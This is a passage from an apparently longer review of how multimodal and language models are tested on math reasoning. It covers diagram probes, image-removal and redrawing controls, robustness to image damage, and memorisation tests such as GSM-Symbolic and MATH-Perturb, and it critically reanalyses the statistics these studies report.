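A larger problem with the comparison between kinds of fine-tuning is that the datasets also differ in length and difficulty. Worked examples in Vision-R1's image-and-text data average 822 tokens, and a model solves 96% of the problems. In DeepMath, the text-only collection used for comparison, examples average 8,208 tokens and a model solves 75%. The weaker results of fine-tuning on images and text could therefore come mostly from short, easy examples rather than from the images. Chung and colleagues acknowledge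 the difference in difficulty, and they list as a limitation that they used released models instead of controlled retraining. Revisual-R1 also had an extra round of reinforcement learning on text, which the comparison does not control for.

### Eight drawings of the same facts

The six altered diagrams add random lines, add random shapes, mirror the drawing, rotate it, rename its points or place it beside an unrelated diagram. None of these changes the answer, so they are variants in which only the picture differs. The consistency rate compares the model's answers to every pair of drawings:

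consistency rate = average over problems of (pairs of drawings with the same answer / all pairs)

Eight drawings of one problem form 28 pairs. If a model answers 50° on six drawings and 40° on the other two, the answers match in 15 + 1 = 16 pairs, so the agreement rate for that problem is 57%.

As the table shows, reinforcement learning raised the consistency rate in every case, while fine-tuning on images and text lowered it from 31.0% to 24.0% and 21.1%. R1-ShareVL's consistency rose by more than its accuracy. The rate also counts repeated wrong answers. R1-ShareVL was right on 34.2% of the drawings on average, so two of its answers can both be right at most 34.2% of the time, and at least seven of the 41.3 points in its consistency rate must come from giving the same wrong answer twice.

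Testing on the original diagrams alone would have missed part of the damage from fine-tuning on images and text. At that stage, Vision-R1 lost 0.4 points on the originals but 6.4 on the redrawn diagrams. R1-Onevision gained 0.7 points on the originals and lost 3.4 on the redrawn ones. Chung and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a familiar style of drawing.

The differences between alterations are clearest in the stronger models. OpenAI's o3 scored 61.4% on the plain redrawing and about the same on mirrored (61.7%) and rotated (62.9%) versions. New point names lowered the score to 57.8%, a second diagram alongside to 55.8%, extra lines to 51.9% and extra shapes to 49.9%. Claude Sonnet 4, in its thinking mode, likewise scored 67.0% with rotation but 51.0% with extra lines. Extra objects were therefore a much bigger problem for both models than a change of orientation. Some drop is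 unsurprising, because clutter makes a diagram harder for people too.

### What an integration error can contain

As training improved reading and reasoning, a growing share of the remaining errors fell into the integration category. An earlier version of the paper called integration a dominant source of remaining errors. The latest version more cautiously treats the category as a residual, containing the errors that the other two tests don't explain.

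Part of the growth follows from the definition, because a model can make an integration error only on a problem where it passes every probe. If errors were independent, a model that reads 64% of single facts correctly would pass seven probes on about 4% of problems, and one that reads 77% correctly would do so on about 16%. Real reading errors cluster on hard diagrams, which would raise both figures. Integration errors would still be possible on more problems as reading improves, even if the model is no worse at combining what it reads with what it knows.

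Chung and colleagues argue that an integration error can't come from an untested fact, because the probes cover all the information from the diagram that the formal solution needs. They concede that it may come from lower-level difficulties, such as locating the correct angle or segment in the drawing. A probe directs the model to what it should look for, so a model that can say which of two named angles measures 45° may still not find that angle by itself in the middle of a solution, which most people would call a failure of perception.

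Lucky guesses are another source, because each probe has two options and a model that can't read a fact still passes half the time. If all of o3's misses are failed guesses and are independent of each other, it reads about 91% of the facts. About a quarter of the problems on which it passes seven probes would then include at least one lucky guess. For OVR after reinforcement learning, with a reading score of 76%, the same calculation gives more than nine in ten. Clustered errors would lower these numbers, but probably not enough to make passing every probe good evidence that a weak model has read the whole diagram.

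Random error is harder to judge. Most of the open models ran at temperature 0, so a second run would normally give the same answer. The exceptions include Vision-R1, which ran at 0.6 to stop it from repeating itself, and the closed models, which used their providers' default settings. The paper's confidence intervals for the effects of training account for variation due to the choice of problems but not for randomness within a run.

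Even a repeatable answer can depend on incidental details of the drawing. o3 gave the same answer to two drawings of the same facts only 59% of the time, so it may solve a problem from text, fail on one drawing of it, and succeed on another. Counting only the problems where the model fails on most of the eight drawings would give more convincing evidence of a lasting difficulty with combining the two skills.

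To see whether the results extend beyond geometry, Chung and colleagues assembled 107 problems on other subjects from six existing benchmarks. Training again changed mainly the categories that involve reading errors, though less reliably. Fine-tuning on text also clearly reduced pure reasoning errors, which it had not done in geometry. Because these problems have no formal list of facts, people had to correct and complete the descriptions by hand, and the categories are less exact.

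### One model describes and another reasons

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) separated reading from reasoning in a different way. A vision-language model describes the image in words, and a language model then answers the question from the description alone. If the language model stays the same, differences in the final score reflect how much useful information each description contains. The main tests used GPT-3.5 as the language model and MMStar as the benchmark. MMStar consists of general questions about images, and mathematics is one of its six categories.

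The instructions for the description strongly affected the score. Using GPT-4o's descriptions, the reasoner answered 48.4% of questions correctly when GPT-4o received a standard request, and 54.5% when the reasoner first read the question and asked for the relevant details. On the mathematics questions, the score rose from 47.6% to 52.0%. A model can see a fact but leave it out of its description, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model sees poorly. MathLens avoids this problem by asking about each fact directly.

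Most small models did better when GPT-3.5 did the reasoning, especially on questions that needed a lot of it. This suggests that weak reasoning limited their performance, since their descriptions contained enough information for a better reasoner to use. The size of a model's own language component affected its descriptions much less. With the more specific instructions, descriptions from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT led to a score of 42.7%, and those from a 34-billion-parameter version led to 44.0%.

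The most direct evidence on integration comes from having GPT-4o describe the image and then reason from its own description. It scored about 61% this way and 61.6% when it answered directly. If reading and reasoning at once had greatly reduced GPT-4o's accuracy, splitting the task should have raised its score. It didn't, although details missing from the descriptions could have cancelled out a benefit from splitting.

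Splitting the task helped on SeePhys Pro and on the printed MATH-500 problems, but not on MMStar. This may be because a text description can capture everything in a printed problem but usually omits much of a photograph.

MathLens and Prism also measure different losses. On MathLens, GPT-4o scores ten points lower with the diagram than with a perfect description, a gap that includes both misread facts and any trouble combining reading with reasoning. Prism compares the model's own description with the image, and a fact that the model misreads is likely to be wrong in both. Testing GPT-4o on its own descriptions of the MathLens diagrams would split the ten-point gap in two. The drop from the perfect description to its own would measure what it loses by misreading or omitting facts, and any further drop with the diagram would measure what it loses by reading and reasoning together.

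## Removing, redrawing or degrading the figure

Describing a figure in words changes the question as well as the picture. Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and alter only the picture, by removing it, redrawing it in another style, degrading its pixels or changing the facts it shows.

In the triangle problem, nobody can work out the answer without the figure. A hand-drawn copy with the same labels leaves the answer at 50°, and so does a blurred copy if the labels remain legible. Changing the label at B from 45° to 65° makes angle ADC 65 + 35 = 100°, so the answer becomes (180 − 100) / 2 = 40°. Some of these changes separate a model that ignores the figure from one that reads it well, and others don't:

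| Change | Correct answer | Model that ignores the figure | Model that reads the figure well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image withheld | same | same score | lower score, if the question needs the figure |
| Figure redrawn in another style | same | same answers | same answers |
| Pixels damaged | same | same answers | same answers until details become illegible |
| Facts in the figure changed | different | same answer, now wrong | new answer, right |

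### Questions without their images

How many questions a model can answer without the images (a question-only control) depends heavily on the benchmark. In *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on five sets of mathematics problems with and without their images.

| Benchmark | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Difference (points) |
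|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| MATH-Vision | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| MathVerse | 25.4 | 46.8 | 21.4 |
| MathVista | 30.7 | 53.1 | 22.4 |
| We-Math | 33.9 | 68.3 | 34.4 |

*GPT-4o's scores from Liu and colleagues. GeoQA consists mainly of multiple-choice questions on plane geometry, and We-Math of visual problems sorted by the concepts they need.*

GPT-4o scored almost as well on GeoQA without the images, but on We-Math it lost half its score without them. The text of some geometry questions contains everything needed to draw the figure. In one that the team found, the bisectors of angles B and C in a triangle meet at O, angle A is 110°, and the task is to find angle BOC. The text is enough to solve it, because the two half-angles add up to (180 − 110) / 2 = 35°, which leaves 180 − 35 = 145° for angle BOC.

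Multiple-choice questions also allow guessing, which makes models look less dependent on images than they are. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this:

share of accuracy kept without the image = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

Before the correction, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. The high share on MathVerse is unsurprising because some versions of each problem state most of the facts in the text.

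The wording of the prompt can also affect how well a model scores without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks without telling the models. On average, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, before any correction for guessing. The models often described details of pictures they had never received. When the team told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its score dropped markedly. Researchers who tell a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much it can answer without one.

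The newest models can still depend almost entirely on the image when the questions require it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested everyday visual inferences, such as whether a car fits between two parked ones, and required free-form answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), whose questions include visual mathematics, found that six open models lost 34 to 61 points without the image.

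A model with a high question-only score can often answer without the figure, but it may still use the figure when given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares responses with and without the image to flag answers that may not depend on it, but treats the flag only as a proxy.

### Training with the wrong images

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models learn anything from the figures in mathematics training data. They trained four small models of the same design, each on the training data of a published mathematics model. In the last stage of training, they used the correct images, shuffled the images among the questions, or left them out. With shuffled images, average accuracy on the five benchmarks fell by only 0.6 to 3.6 points. Without images, it rose by 0.2 points for one model and fell by 2.9 to 3.7 for the others.

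The experiment suggests that the last stage of training taught the models little more about figures, which is a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that such models make minimal use of visual information. All four models had already gone through two stages of training with correctly matched images, so they could read pictures to some degree before the mathematics stage began, and they may still have used figures during the test. The effect of training on shuffled images also wasn't always small, as MathLLaVA lost 10.9 points on MathVista. On MATH-Vision, the models scored only 7% to 10% even with the correct images, so their scores couldn't fall much.

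The team found a much larger effect in general-purpose training, where shuffling the images cut accuracy on VQA v2 from 79.2% to 46.2%. But that model had no earlier fine-tuning on matched images, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between mathematics and other subjects.

The GeoQA scores are doubtful for another reason. The model MultiMath scored 74.4% on the original questions, but it answered only 7.1% correctly both before and after the team shuffled the answer options, so its score evidently depended on their order.

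### Three drawings of each problem in MathSight

In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) changed how each figure looked without changing the information in it. Their 661 university-level problems, 82% of them in calculus, come from a company's unpublished documents, which makes contamination unlikely. Five graduate students copied the figures by hand. The team photographed both the copies and printouts of the originals, then cropped and shrank all the photos to match the originals in size.

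| Model | Original (%) | Hand-drawn (%) | Photographed printout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.9 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking mode | 35.6 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

*Selected scores on MathSight from Wang and colleagues.*

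Most of the differences are small, and Wang and colleagues describe them as not statistically significant. GPT-5 may be an exception. The paper's breakdown by problem implies that GPT-5 solved 55 problems with the original figure but not with the version on which it scored lowest, and only 25 with that version but not with the original. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

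However, something besides the drawings must also have affected the scores. Twelve of the 14 models and settings did better with the photographed printouts than with the originals, although a photo of a printout adds no information. Random error or uneven grading probably accounts for part of this. The paper gives two different scores for GPT-4o on the original figures, 36.9% and 38.4%.

GPT-5 got all three versions right or all three wrong on 82.3% of the problems, and Qwen3-VL did so on 81.5%. Most of these consistent results were failures, since GPT-5 got 48.1% of the problems wrong in every version. Of the problems each model solved at least once, GPT-5 solved only 66% in all three versions and Qwen3-VL solved 62%. The models were not run repeatedly on identical images, so it is unclear how much of the variation between versions is random.

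Wang and colleagues interpret the high consistency as evidence that models rely on the text and hardly use the figure. But a model that read every figure perfectly would be just as consistent. The paper's test of image size is weak evidence against their interpretation, because in about three quarters of the comparisons a model scored higher with the larger version of the same picture, by up to 4.2 points.

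### A higher score without the figures

In MathSight, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B scored higher with the question text alone (50.5%) than with the images included (40.9%). The language-only Qwen3 of the same size scored about 24% on the same text, and 29% when it also received captions of the images.

Many of the figures may only illustrate what the text already states, because the team chose problems for clarity, solvability and variety. That could explain why a model does equally well without the figures, but not a gain of almost ten points when they are removed. And if the text were enough, the language-only Qwen3 should have done well too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images act as noise, and that training on images gave Qwen3-VL some structural knowledge that helps even when there is no image.

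Their result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B makes this hard to accept. The model scored 61.7% without images and 33.7% with them. The text-only score would make a 3-billion-parameter model much better at university mathematics than Qwen3-VL-235B working from the same text, or GPT-5 working with the figures. A fault in the text-only runs or in their grading is more likely.

The scores with images also look suspicious, because GPT-5 is only 12 points ahead of this very small model. Wang and colleagues observe that models tend to solve and fail the same problems, and infer that they share the same limits, but wrong reference answers would also produce this pattern. On the benchmark's text-only problems, the language model Doubao-seed-1.6 passed 91.2% of the proofs but only 33.1% of the other questions. Unless the proof grading was very lenient, this also suggests a problem with the reference answers or with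 how the grader compared the model's answers to them.

The paper's own examples of model errors support this suspicion. It prints five, all without figures, and in four of them the model's mathematics is right. One asks for the general solution of

y″ − 7y′ + 10y = 100x

The model's solution contains the term 10x + 7, while the reference has −10x − 7. Substituting y = 10x + 7 into the left side gives 0 − 70 + 100x + 70 = 100x, so the model is right and the reference is wrong. The reference answer to a probability question is also wrong. In the two other cases, the paper counts a correct answer as an error because of its form. For example, the model answered c = −4 instead of choosing the option with that value. Five chosen examples can't show how common such faults are, but the same process produced the problems that include figures.

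Wang and colleagues also conclude that images matter less as problems get harder. To show this, they would need to compare the effect of images at several levels of difficulty, but 603 of the 661 problems are at graduate level, which leaves only 58 at other levels. MathSight is reasonable evidence that redrawing a figure usually makes little difference to these models, but weak evidence that they don't use the figure.

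### Blurred, stretched and cropped images

Damaged images test how well a model copes with a poor picture, but only on questions where the picture matters. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore combined the damage with a question-only control. They tested 11 open models on samples of MMBench, a set of general questions about images, and MMMU-Pro. They applied 49 kinds of change to the images, most of them at three strengths, and calculated

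visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images

relative loss = (accuracy with clean images − accuracy with damaged images) / visual gain

The most harmful change, a strong resampling of the image, lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 31 points on MMBench and nine on MMMU-Pro. But images had added only 11.9 points to scores on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. The resampling removed 73% of that gain on MMMU-Pro and 66% on MMBench, so the smaller point drop on MMMU-Pro does not mean the models were more robust there.

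A steady score can be a sign of a weak model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly and lost at most 9.0 points. Its thinking version scored 50.0% but lost up to 23.1 points.

Damage that looks mild to people could do more harm than damage that looks severe. A weak "glass blur", which displaces nearby pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest that displaced pixels disrupt the patches the encoder works with, whereas a darker image keeps its local shapes. If so, geometry figures could be vulnerable to this kind of blur, because tick marks and small labels cover few pixels. But glass blur did less harm at its stronger settings, so those settings may not be in a sensible order.

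Some of the changes also alter the correct answer. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. Inverting the colours changes the colour of a car, for example, but the benchmark keeps the old answer key. Part of these drops may therefore come from marking correct descriptions of the altered picture as wrong.

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to multiple-choice questions from MathVista and two chemistry benchmarks. On MathVista, these changes lowered scores only slightly on average, from 60.2% to 58.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *BRUCE* also tested cutting away growing parts of each image from one side. GPT-4.1 still averaged 59.7%, while InternVL2.5-8B fell from 71.9% to 34.4%. Without a question-only score, it's hard to tell whether GPT-4.1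 compensated for the missing parts or didn't need them. LLaVA-NeXT scored 32.4% with clean images and averaged 32.4% with damaged ones, perhaps because it gave the same answers whatever the image showed.

Some of the other scores are hard to believe. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 32.0% on the clean MathVista questions, although Kimi measured about 90% for the older Gemini 3 Pro on MathVista. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions with clean images and 13.6% with parts of the images missing. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, partly because repeated runs with the same prompts and answer parser gave the same result, but a faulty parser would also fail the same way every time.

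For most models, the largest group of errors after cropping was classified as failures of symbolic reasoning. But the models had answered these questions correctly with the whole image, so the missing part of the image is the more direct cause.

### When the new figure changes the answer

Liu and colleagues built HC-M3D, a benchmark of 1,851 multiple-choice questions, mainly on plane geometry. Annotators rewrote questions where necessary so that a solver needs the figure. In the question about angle BOC, they deleted the 110° from the text so that the solver must read it from the figure. For 429 questions, they also provided a second, similar figure that leads to a different answer. In one pair, the only difference is that points G and H are swapped.

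| Model | Accuracy on paired questions (%) | Both figures right (%) | Same answer to both figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.3 | 20.3 | 51.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.3 | 16.6 | 34.0 |
| MathLLaVA | 37.2 | 8.4 | 75.3 |

*Selected scores on HC-M3D from Liu and colleagues, for models of 2024.*

A model that gives the same answer to both figures can be right on at most one. GPT-4o was right on exactly one figure in 53.4% of the pairs (2 × (45.8 − 19.1)). When it got one figure right, it had a 42% chance (19.1 / 45.8) of getting the other right, slightly below its average accuracy of 45.8%. On DynaMath, a model that solved one variant was much more likely to solve the next, because some seed problems are easier than others. On HC-M3D, GPT-4o's tendency to repeat its answer seems to cancel this effect.

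A model that repeats its answer may have looked at both figures and missed the difference, rather than ignored them, because the two are deliberately similar. GPT-4o also changed its answer on 58% of the pairs, so it wasn't ignoring figures in general. Liu and colleagues suspect that the image encoder loses small details. When they added more encoders to one of their small models, its scores on general image questions improved, but its accuracy on HC-M3D fell from 45.4% to about 40%.

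These results also explain why models can appear consistent on MathSight and unreliable on DynaMath. A hand-drawn copy of a graph has the same correct answer as the original, so a model that ignores the graph doesn't change its answer. Moving the graph's corner, as DynaMath does, can change the correct answer, so the same model can fail. A model that reads the overall shape but misses small details would show much the same pattern. Mirroring or rotating a drawing in MathLens also hardly affected o3.

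Changing the figure's style and, separately, its facts on the same problems would make the results easier to interpret. A model whose answers vary when only the style changes is either misreading some of the drawings or making random errors. If the facts change and the model keeps its answer, it has missed or ignored the change. If it also gives that answer without any image, the figure probably had little influence on the answer.

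## Testing for memorised answers

A model that keeps its answer after the figure changes may have missed the change, or it may be reproducing something it learned in training. Researchers use the word memorisation for several different things, and a test that detects one can miss the others. Four of them matter here. The examples come from the triangle problem, in which the segments AD and DC are equal, and from a picture of a chair:

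| What the model does | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a test item | It reproduces the published solution after seeing only part of the question | Compare its output with the published text, or its scores on published and new problems |
| Repeats a familiar answer | It still answers 50° after the label at B changes from 45° to 65° | Change the problem so that the answer changes, then count the old answers |
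| Applies a familiar method where it no longer fits | The equal segments are now AD and AC, which makes the answer 80°, but it still treats the angles at A and C as equal | Make a small change that defeats the old method |
| Lets an expectation override the image | It counts four legs on a chair that has five | Alter a picture of a familiar object, then count the expected answers |

A model can recall a test item only if it has seen that item. But it can pick up a habit from thousands of ordinary isosceles triangles, or know how many legs a chair has, without having seen any benchmark. Removing test problems from the training data would not change that habit or that knowledge.

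### New names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test for memorised answers uses only text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. In one original problem, 62 toys include 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls, so there are 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The variants change the numbers but need the same steps.

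Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested 25 language models, mainly small open ones. Most scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Scores also differed across the 50 sets of variants. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The team suggests that some test problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

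The difference between the effects of changing names and changing numbers is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. If only the names change, a model that recites the old answer will still be right. New numbers would make the recited answer wrong, but they can also make the arithmetic harder.

### Two statistical reanalyses

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) points out that each model's score on the originals is based on only 100 questions. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about three points (√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032). Phi-3.5-mini's drop from 88.0% to 82.1% is less than twice that. When each model's scores were compared separately, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

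The spread between sets isn't surprising either. If a model has an independent 82% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 17 percentage points.

The other models may also have been affected, but 100 questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points. When ICLR Blogposts compared the largest model from each of seven families together, the decline was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%.

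A more serious problem is that the variants use larger numbers. The toy template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem. ICLR Blogposts measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths. From this it estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. But the estimate comes from a single template, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it fell by less than one point with the same change.

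Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the numbers in all the templates and found that they were systematically larger than in the originals. They then reran 20 of the open models. To measure how much arithmetic a question involves, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The original toy problem contains 62, 31, 8 and 9, so γ ≈ 5.1. A variant with 300 toys, 60 blocks, 50 animals and 40 rings has γ ≈ 7.6. Długosz and colleagues fitted each model's results to an equation of this form, where p is the chance of a correct answer:

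log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + c·γ + uₜ

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. If b is still clearly below zero with γ in the equation, something other than larger numbers makes the variants harder.

Without γ in the equation, eight of the 20 models had a significant difference between originals and variants, a larger share than ICLR Blogposts found, perhaps because the equation compares each original with its own variants. With γ included, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. One of the eight, Phi-2, also showed no significant difference when it wrote Python code and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic.

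Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. The evidence for these two is thin, because the difference stopped being significant when the team rewrote the worked examples in the prompt but kept the same test questions. It isn't obvious why the style of the examples should matter if the models had memorised the answers. The team accepts that the two models may simply be sensitive to formatting.

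### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues' second test is closer to the misuse of a familiar method. They added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did much worse on these questions, and here all the drops are also significant in the reanalysis by ICLR Blogposts.

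*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous. In the original study, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple never released its questions, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems, and found a similar drop. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. One rejected clause gave an item's price last month alongside its current price. On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

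This is good evidence that ambiguity inflated the drop. But the filter probably also kept the clauses that are easiest to dismiss, such as a discount for purchases larger than the one in the question. A second AI judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which clauses are ambiguous, although the drop also disappeared with the more lenient selection. The kiwi problem doesn't seem ambiguous. It asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones count. Subtracting them was a mistake, and a habit of using every number in a word problem would explain it.

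### When the old method fails in MATH-Perturb

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested for memorisation using 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, both with new answers. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different method.

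In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in ten of them the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must therefore still be neighbours, with the middle one presenting second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can present second, and that person's two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 favourable choices. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

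Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution correctly stated that the three must sit together, but then reduced the problem to the original one and gave the answer 1/12. When Huang and colleagues ran the question 20 times, Claude answered correctly in 10 runs. They attribute three of the 10 wrong answers to this reduction. A person who had never seen the original could make the same mistake by forgetting to check the order, so the answer 1/12 doesn't prove that Claude had memorised the original.

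Another case is stronger evidence of memorisation. The original problem asks for all integer solutions of an equation, and the hard version asks for the smallest solution of a similar equation. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original question required, instead of only 10.

Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's public training set and 115 from its test set. Models are more likely to have trained on the first group, so comparing results on the two groups helps test for memorisation.

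| Model | Training set, original (%) | Training set, simple change (%) | Test set, original (%) | Test set, simple change (%) | All, original (%) | All, hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 36.6 | 10.0 |
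| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 21.2 | 5.7 |

*Selected scores from Huang and colleagues, without tools.*

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is the clearest case of memorisation. It lost 25 points when problems from the training set were changed slightly, but lost none when problems from the test set were. If the changes had simply made the arithmetic harder, both scores should have fallen. Llama-3.1-8B shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and o1-mini shows almost none of it.

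All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions. This alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the annotators deliberately made these versions harder. If remembered solutions were the main cause of the drop, it should also be larger for problems from the training set. For GPT-4o it was larger (31 points, against 23 for other problems), but for o1-mini and Claude it was about three points smaller.

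The content of the wrong answers is more informative than the size of the drop. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers on the hard versions matched the original problem's answer.

Showing the large closed models the original problem with its solution fixed 24% to 40% of their errors on the hard versions, but it also made them fail many problems they had solved before. For most models, the net gain was below five points. A worked example in the prompt can therefore mislead a model in the same way as a memorised solution.

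### Changed numbers in geometry problems

Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *GeoLaux*, a benchmark of plane geometry problems with figures, taken from Chinese high-school entrance exams. They selected 159 calculation problems with solutions of at most eight steps, had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers, and checked the results by hand.

In one of these problems, the diameter AB of a circle with centre O crosses a chord CD at E, at an angle of 45°. F is the midpoint of CD, and the line from F through O meets the circle at G. AE is 5 and BE is 1, and the task is to find FG. The diameter is 6, so the radius OG is 3 and OE is 3 − 1 = 2. OF is perpendicular to the chord, so OF = 2 × sin 45° = √2 and FG = OF + OG = 3 + √2. The changed version doubles AE and BE, which doubles the answer to 6 + 2√2, but a model that had memorised the original answer would still give 3 + √2.

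| Model | 1–4 steps, before (%) | 1–4 steps, after (%) | 5–8 steps, before (%) | 5–8 steps, after (%) | Gave the old answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.2 | 95.2 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode | 89.7 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 1.3 |

*Final-answer accuracy before and after the numbers changed, from Fu and colleagues.*

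Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 gave the old answer most often, on four problems (2.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy dropped the most, by 4.3 points, but with so few problems this could be chance. It got at least 23 of the changed problems wrong and gave the old answer to only two.

This is good evidence that the models had not stored the answers to these problems. Fu and colleagues go further and take it as strong evidence of genuine reasoning, but a model that had memorised the steps for solving the circle problem could put in the new lengths and still be right. The example also doesn't test whether a model looks at the figure, because the new lengths are in the question text and doubling them leaves the figure's shape unchanged. The problems come from exams of the previous two years, so they had less time to spread online than those in older benchmarks such as MathVista.

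The team also checked directly for leaks by querying models on 150 of the problems with three prompts each. They then measured how much text the output shared, in the same order, with the official solutions. The overlap should be high if a model had memorised the solutions. It averaged between 0.01% and 0.13%, which Fu and colleagues consider typical of unleaked data.

These values are suspiciously low, because two independent solutions to the same geometry problem normally share point names, numbers and stock phrases. The measure may have missed even this ordinary overlap. It also covers only text, so it would not detect a model that had learned to connect a figure with its final answer but could not reproduce any of the solution.

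Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can reveal such a leak, because a model that has memorised the correct letter will fail when the order changes. MultiMath's performance on GeoQA collapsed after Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, which fits this explanation, though a general preference for certain positions could also contribute.

### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar detail

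Researchers mostly use pictures of everyday things to test whether a model's expectations override the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), by An Vo and colleagues, alters pictures of well-known subjects such as logos, animals, flags and game pieces, and asks models to count or identify what each picture shows. A model that relies on what it knows about the subject will give the usual number instead of the one in the picture.

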